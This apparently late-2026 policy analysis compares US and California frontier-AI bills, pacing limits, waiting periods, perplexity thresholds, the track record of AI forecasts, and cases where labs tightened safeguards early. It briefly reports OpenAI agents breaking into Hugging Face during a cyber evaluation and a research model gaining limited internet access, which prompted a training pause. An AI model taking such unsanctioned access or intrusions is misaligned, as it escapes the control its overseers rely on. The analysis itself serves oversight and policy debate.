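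Three main bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and does not mention a duty to forecast in any of them.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
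| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, which a developer would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release, and limit the growth of capabilities |

Requiring approval before release removes the need to predict a date, because the regulator can wait for a finished model and test it. This works well for dangers that begin with release, but less well for automated AI research, which a company can do with a model it never releases. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by having evaluators test models before internal use too.

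The original FRONTIER Act, proposed in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, would have varied its requirements with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Size is easy to observe and requires no forecast, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

Congress has to do some forecasting, because it must choose when a law takes effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. In 18 months, effective compute would grow 27-fold at a pace of ninefold a year, and 729-fold at twice that pace (81-fold a year). A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards. The bill partly makes up for the delay by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost immediately.

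### Limiting growth

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Supporters of such measures call this "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

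Limiting growth gives a regulator control over something it would otherwise have to predict. Suppose effective compute may grow no more than G-fold in a year, and a developer starts building a safeguard when its model is still a factor of B below the dangerous level. The developer then has at least

log(B) / log(G) years

to finish. With a sixfold buffer, that is almost 10 months if the limit is ninefold growth and almost 20 months if it is threefold. A safeguard that takes a year will be ready in time if B is at least as large as G.

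The limit removes much of the uncertainty about speed, but it does not reduce the uncertainty in the regulator's estimate of the dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous at half the expected level, the sixfold buffer is really threefold, and under the ninefold limit the developer has six months.

A limit on the pace of development has to apply to something measurable. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on capabilities or on the inputs to development. Officials can measure computing power more easily than capabilities, but a limit on computing power alone would not restrict improvements in algorithms, where automated research might speed up progress the most.

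A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, SB 27, would cap the share of a company's computing power that it may spend on frontier research and development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. The bill would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. A cap on the share slows a company once but doesn't limit its growth after that. If the cap cut research from 80 percent of a company's computing power to 20 percent, the company would regain its original amount of computing power for research within a year if its total computing power grew fourfold in that time.

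Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer would work out how fast it could safely advance its capabilities with its current processes and promise not to go faster. This depends more on judgement, since the developer must predict what its safety team can cope with. Forethought also calls for comprehensive measurements and forecasts of the pace of software progress.

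### Waiting periods

Amodei's November essay proposes a speed limit aimed at recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait.

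A simple model shows how much delay this causes. Suppose that building the next model would take R days with the older model's help, and that the new model makes research s times as fast. Without a waiting period, the work takes R/s days. With a wait of w days, shorter than R, the company does w days of work at the old pace and the rest at the new one. The delay is

w + (R − w)/s − R/s = w × (1 − 1/s).

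| Speedup from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The delay is short when AI contributes little to research and approaches the full waiting period when AI contributes a great deal. A regulator could therefore impose the rule early without predicting when research will accelerate, and a false alarm would cause little delay. This is an advantage over a threshold that applies when a company "expects" acceleration.

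A waiting period also limits how quickly one generation can follow another, as long as the older model cannot build a successor during the wait. A 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year, but a 14-day wait would allow 26 and so would hardly limit the pace.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar complaint. If AI is six generations from escaping human control, six waits of 14 days would delay that by at most 84 days, and only if no progress occurred during the waits. If each new model doubled the pace of research, the formula gives only 42 days. Häggström thinks the longer periods are inadequate too, and that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build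 powerful AI first.

The criticism of the 14-day wait seems right if the wait is meant to slow AI down, though the wait may have some value as a rehearsal for a longer one. How long the wait should be depends on what people need to do during it, so setting its length does require a prediction. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a similar study of a new model would fit into 90 days but not into 60. A long laboratory trial of the kind Anthropic supported for biology would probably take more than 90 days.

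A company could also avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Four successive gains of 10 percent compound to 46 percent, yet a company might argue that none of them made a model "significantly" more capable. The waiting period in SB 27 avoids this argument because it starts when the developer last changed the model's weights. However, a safety fix that changes the weights would apparently restart the waiting period, which could discourage developers from making one.

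### Shared thresholds and perplexity

The last of Amodei's five principles is closer to the capability thresholds in existing policies. Parekh summarises it as thresholds that would block models from being trained or deployed unless safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, similarly proposes that developers agree on successive thresholds and be required to show at each one that their safeguards are sufficient before going further. The limits would rise as confidence in safety and people's own abilities increased.

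*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org, explains that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass. Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair for now, since a threshold without a number can't stop anyone. A limit that can be raised could still constrain developers if someone else decided when to raise it.

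Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests using perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November. A lower score is better. For an unseen text of N tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, the formula is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token),

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the logarithm is the natural one, a score of 0.91 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

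| Model or level | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 |

These figures, which overfeed.news collected from the post, make the next milestone look close because the gap between 0.76 and 0.70 is smaller than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

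Some people support basing limits on perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural metric to track and create limits around. Another METR employee prefers perplexity to computing power because it also reflects gains in efficiency. A developer can measure it during training, before anyone uses the model.

Mowshowitz agrees that perplexity is a useful measure but points out that it covers only pretraining, so it misses "at least half the picture". GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated the two models as about equally capable. OpenAI would use the measure alongside other tests,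 and this history suggests that those tests would have to detect much of the progress.

Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. Rivals can't score their models on that code unless OpenAI shares it. A common standard would need text that all the companies could use and none had trained on. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the test set was small.

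Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who raises the most important objection for forecasting. Yudkowsky points out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Developers can often predict fairly well how pretraining loss will fall as they add computing power, so they might be able to say when a model will reach 0.70, but not with similar confidence whether it will then be able to run a research team. A perplexity threshold therefore replaces a forecast of when a dangerous capability will arrive with a forecast of the score at which it will appear. Setting thresholds close together would help, since developers would have to stop and test more often and each step would allow fewer surprises.

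### Who sets the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. A shared limit could preserve a leader's advantage, which is a reason to have someone else choose and enforce it. Amodei's principles do include testers with the power to block releases and training.

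Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched those principles. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei asked for considerably more. Lawmakers will learn which version the company supports when it comments on actual bills.

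Exceptions based on rivals' behavior could bring forecasts back into any of these schemes. Forethought proposes releasing a developer from its speed limit if complying meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Company policies contain similar exceptions, and a company may be able to invoke one based on a forecast about a rival, as Anthropic's old escape clause allowed. CADE Project reports that the AI Office told signatories in July that they should use such "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A legal limit that covered every leading developer would reduce the need for such exceptions, at least within one country.

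Anthropic plans to publish its own framework for the pace of development by 15 January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how quickly development proceeds. Anthropic has promised to explain why if it decides not to publish the framework, but it has not promised to follow the framework unilaterally.

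To be useful, the framework would have to state what Anthropic will measure, how fast that measure may rise, and what the company will do if it rises faster. By the end of November, Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests to perplexity, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not named a specific test.

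## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd judged that someone who expected whatever these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

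Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most other members on the two benchmarks in the table below, so the typical member's forecasts there missed by more than Todd's.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
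|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
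| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |

Todd gives two main reasons for the early misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one.

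The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable in standing to the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. Todd's revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the end of 2026, may be too high.

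### Tournaments and surveys

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Four questions about AI had resolved by the summer of 2025, three on standard benchmark scores and one on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad gold, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent.

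One event with a probability of 2.3 percent could be bad luck, but four surprises in the same direction are hard to explain that way unless a single unexpected burst of progress caused them all. The experts were more accurate only on the AI questions, and across all the tournament's resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

In July 2025 the institute published a study that came closer to an actual capability threshold. The institute had asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this after 2030, but testing for the study showed that an OpenAI model could already do it. Because the model already existed, more frequent testing would have helped the forecasters more than better forecasting. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused pandemic with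 more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI had this ability.

People who follow AI closely forecast its progress fairly well over a single year. AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses them. Forecasters expected the best model to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and it scored 81 percent (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

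How accurate forecasts look also depends on when someone checks them. Six years after 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their forecasts and concluded that, taken as a whole, they were "just right". Yet the researchers had expected AI to fold laundry and win at Angry Birds before it could write high school essays, and the essays came first. Forecasters can be right on average about the pace of progress and still be wrong about which abilities come first, which is a problem for anyone preparing for one particular danger.

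### What company leaders said

Company leaders look much worse when judged by their most famous predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public forecasts. By August, five of its 12 had settled and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The other four were all too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Famous predictions are usually bold, so this sample would tend to make forecasters look too optimistic even if most were not.

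One of the four misses is debatable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Strictly speaking, a forecast that something may happen can't be wrong. Coding agents were doing real work by the end of the year, so the grade depends on how much work counts as joining the workforce.

Amodei's forecast that AI would be "writing 90 percent of" the code by September 2025, as *2025 in AI predictions* records it, is easier to grade but still ambiguous, because it is unclear whose code he meant. AI Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss, as Redwood Research did. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, his forecast came true, but perhaps a year late.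 He may instead have meant all the code in the world, but nobody measures how much of that AI writes.

OpenAI's research goals show how a forecast can come true without outsiders learning much from it. In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

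Two months later OpenAI published more detailed results. Without human help, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They did well at checking on training runs but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models. These results are consistent with the September announcement, because a system that "can" do tasks of several days may still fail at most of them, and people were directing the intern. But Altman's original statement gave no success rate, so OpenAI could have declared the goal met at different levels of ability. The March 2028 goal has the same defect. The company could fix it by stating now which tasks a "legitimate" researcher must complete, and how often.

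Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" is close to its deadline. By early December 2026, AI had met the standard of a Nobel laureate in mathematics, at least if the measure is solving famous problems. But the forecast covered most disciplines, and most of them have no agreed test. Redwood Research's deadline of July 2027 is a reasonable date to judge the forecast. The phrase "as soon as early 2027" in Anthropic's October roadmap is so loose that nobody is likely to prove it wrong.

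### Extending a trend

Forecasters can extend a measured trend instead of asking people for their judgement. The most widely used trend is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

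P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, k is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If k is 1, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR estimated that the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks and recalculated the horizons of the same models. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving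 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new and harder set of tasks and reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is again about 109 days.

If a milestone is a horizon of H hours, the current horizon is h and the doubling time is D, the wait is

D × log₂(H/h).

Take a milestone of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Wait | Arrival |
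|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes, March 2025 | 7 months | 54 months | September 2029 |
| 50 minutes, March 2025 | 3.6 months | 28 months | July 2027 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 18 months | June 2028 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 9 months | September 2027 |

In March 2025, the choice of doubling time changed the forecast date by 26 months. A developer who needed a year to build a safeguard would have started in September 2028 based on the slower trend and in July 2026 based on the faster one. By November 2026, the two dates were only nine months apart because fewer doublings remained. The seven-month trend would have put the horizon at about six hours that November, less than a quarter of what METR measured, though this comparison is rough because the tasks had changed.

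Errors in the time horizon itself matter less than errors in its doubling time. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent under every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

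Extending the trend also requires guessing whether its growth rate will change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

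*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it is to score even a careful forecast. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model measured by then had a horizon of about five hours. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. But the confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks left. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR obtained it on different tasks. The forecast may therefore have been roughly right, and Cotra may have been too quick to call it conservative.

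### What a time horizon leaves out

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Real jobs are rarely like that, and METR found that agents' measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

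The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap makes the famous charts badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. Naam used an index of many benchmarks to estimate the frontier in September at a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of around 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of around nine minutes. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the ratios to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

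These numbers probably exaggerate the gap. Real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as written, and an 80 percent standard is very sensitive to them. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But even a tenfold gap would be more than three doublings, or about a year at the current pace. Anyone using METR's trend to predict when AI will do a researcher's actual job should add a delay of unknown length.

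A smaller problem is that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in earlier years may have been easier to achieve than it looked. Models' time horizons are now far above that range, and for longer tasks difficulty rises close to linearly with the logarithm of task length, so this finding gives no reason to expect a slowdown.

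### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed public forecast of the period. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project considered this the single most likely path, but its median dates were later because more things could delay such a path than shorten it.

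Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. They estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were lower than predicted, at 74.5 percent in mid-2025 instead of 85 percent.

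Slower progress would delay every milestone. The scenario put automated coding in January 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027, 21 and 32 months after it appeared. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, those intervals become 32 and 49 months, so automated coding would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in the spring of 2029. At 75 percent, they would arrive in August 2027 and about November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

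Two of their corrections are more informative than the overall grade. First, a graph they had shared of coding time horizons contained an error. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace shown on the graph but 104 percent of the pace their model implied, so it was either about a third slower than forecast or almost exactly as forecast, depending on which is used. Second, they lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Part of their error was therefore that they overestimated AI at the time of the forecast, whereas the biosecurity experts had underestimated it.

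The AI 2027 forecasters' expectations have moved back and forth. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In November, METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the scenario, and the forecasters revised their views again. A company that reset its security plans after each revision would have slowed its security work in the winter and rushed it by the autumn.

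### Forecasts that came too soon

For most of the field's history, the famous errors in forecasting AI were overestimates of progress, so the recent underestimates do not mean that AI always arrives early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for one to beat the champion in a match. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

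Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In 2016, Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride services by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected most of the company's rides to be in self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. But Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so the technology existed roughly when the optimists expected it. Making it reliable enough for other cities took years longer.

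Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar mistake in 2016 when he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within five years. He has since conceded that his job predictions were wrong (Bolt, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*). AI has made radiologists more productive without replacing them.

The lesson of self-driving cars does not apply directly to dangerous capabilities, which can require much less reliability than driving. A car has to handle nearly every situation it meets, while a hacker can run an attack a thousand times and needs it to work only once. An AI that succeeds one time in a hundred is useless as a driver but could be very useful to a hacker. Weapons work probably falls somewhere in between, since a failed experiment wastes weeks and materials.

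### Which errors matter to a rule

Getting the date of a benchmark score wrong is the most visible forecasting error and often the least harmful, because a rule that applies when a model reaches the score will still take effect at the right moment. But a wrong date can leave people unprepared. Todd expected FrontierMath scores of 97 percent in 2030, and AI was nearly there in September 2026. A developer that had scheduled a safeguard for 2030 would have been without it for more than three years. *2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That forecast was wrong, but it would have served someone preparing for the event far better than the survey's forecast of 2054.

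A mistake about how a benchmark relates to a danger is harder to correct, because measuring the benchmark better doesn't help. People have both underestimated and overestimated what AI's performance on a task implies. Todd assumed that AI that could solve hard problems with known answers would still be far from making new discoveries, but the gap turned out to be small. Hinton assumed that AI that could read scans well would soon be able to do a radiologist's job. If a test score triggers a rule, this kind of mistake can make the rule apply years too early or too late, even if the score was forecast perfectly.

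Overconfidence harms planning mainly by understating the chance that a capability arrives early. In the earlier example, a forecast with a median of 24 months and a spread of 0.6 put the 10th percentile at month 11. Suppose the median is right but the spread should have been 1.0. The chance that the capability arrives before month 11 is then about 22 percent, more than double the 10 percent the planner assumed. Scoring rules can detect this kind of error, but only with many forecasts. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated range, but five is too few to judge calibration.

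Even the larger collections contain less information than they appear to, because their forecast errors are related. Scores in mathematics and programming, the length of software tasks and company revenue all rose faster than expected, probably because of the same acceleration. If the errors in ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, the ten provide about as much evidence of a forecaster's general bias as one and a half independent forecasts. The past 18 months are therefore good evidence that most people missed one acceleration, but weak evidence that they will miss the next change of pace in the same direction. Forecasters have also corrected themselves. Todd's predictions improved after the end of 2025, so adjusting further for last year's bias might overcorrect.

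Nearly all the resolved forecasting questions concern benchmarks, revenue or mathematical achievements, because those are easy to score. Hardly any concern when a model will cross a threshold in a safety policy, although that is where governance most needs a track record. For biological weapons, Anthropic's experience suggests that it may still be unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold even after the model is on sale.

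## Cases in which AI companies acted before a threshold was confirmed

At least four times since May 2025, an AI company has strengthened its safeguards or slowed its work because of a capability threshold it could not yet confirm crossing. Two of the cases concern biological weapons and one concerns cyberattacks. The fourth, and most complicated, concerns the automation of AI research at Anthropic.

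### Two precautions in biology

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had prepared them because of a forecast, and applied them because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its weapons threshold. The protections require computing power and staff time, and classifiers that block dangerous questions will also block some harmless ones. But they allowed the company to release the model before it knew whether the threshold had been crossed.

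Nobody has since established whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its protective classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report for security specialists. As a result, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". A company can act early on a forecast and still be poorly protected if nobody checks that its safeguards work.

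OpenAI forecast in June 2025 that its upcoming models would reach its High level in biology. The following month it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took on the same kinds of burdens as Anthropic. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on weaker models, which probably reduced the burden.

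In the same month, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that an existing OpenAI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. This is the closest thing to later evidence, and it makes a false alarm less likely, but answering a virologist's questions is easier than guiding a novice through the work.

Once the safeguards were running, extending them to the next model took little extra effort, so neither company had much reason to find out whether the threshold had been crossed. A precaution can therefore protect people but also mean that no one ever checks the forecast that prompted it.

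### OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI gave a preliminary warning that Astra, its next model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI already knew that its models could attack a real target during a test, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

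The framework requires safeguards against a Critical model during development as well as before release, so waiting for confirmation would have been a poor option. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also added monitoring that, according to Constantin, increased the required computing power by about 20 percent.

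The monitoring may have slowed work more than the pause did. If it applied to all of a company's work, the same computers would do a sixth less. A company whose computing power triples every year would need two months to make up that difference, compared with two weeks for the pause. Two months is an upper limit, since some work presumably needs no monitoring.

In September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping all training and evaluation of its most capable models. It did so because a research model had gained limited internet access, not because of a forecast.

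The best outside evidence came in December from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the institute reported that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra initial access, but the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. It concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both models.

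OpenAI's warning therefore proved correct within weeks. That was enough time to add monitoring, but not to build a safeguard that takes a year. The previous generation gave little sign of what was coming, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, so its results confirmed the danger but did not show whether OpenAI's protections would stop a determined attacker.

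### Early evidence on Anthropic's AI research threshold

A cyber threshold depends on what one model can do. Anthropic's AI research threshold can also depend on how fast the whole company is progressing, which is much harder to observe.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research in any field. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasoning. METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered the danger of full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before it could replace the researchers.

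METR also criticised a survey of how employees used the models. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, along with other evidence to serve as a leading indicator.

On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of what had happened since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. This is reasonable evidence about a model that people have used for months, but it comes too late to help decide whether to build or release one. Anthropic's evidence was also difficult for outsiders to use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated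 R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for acceleration and the survey among the non-public evidence the company relied on.

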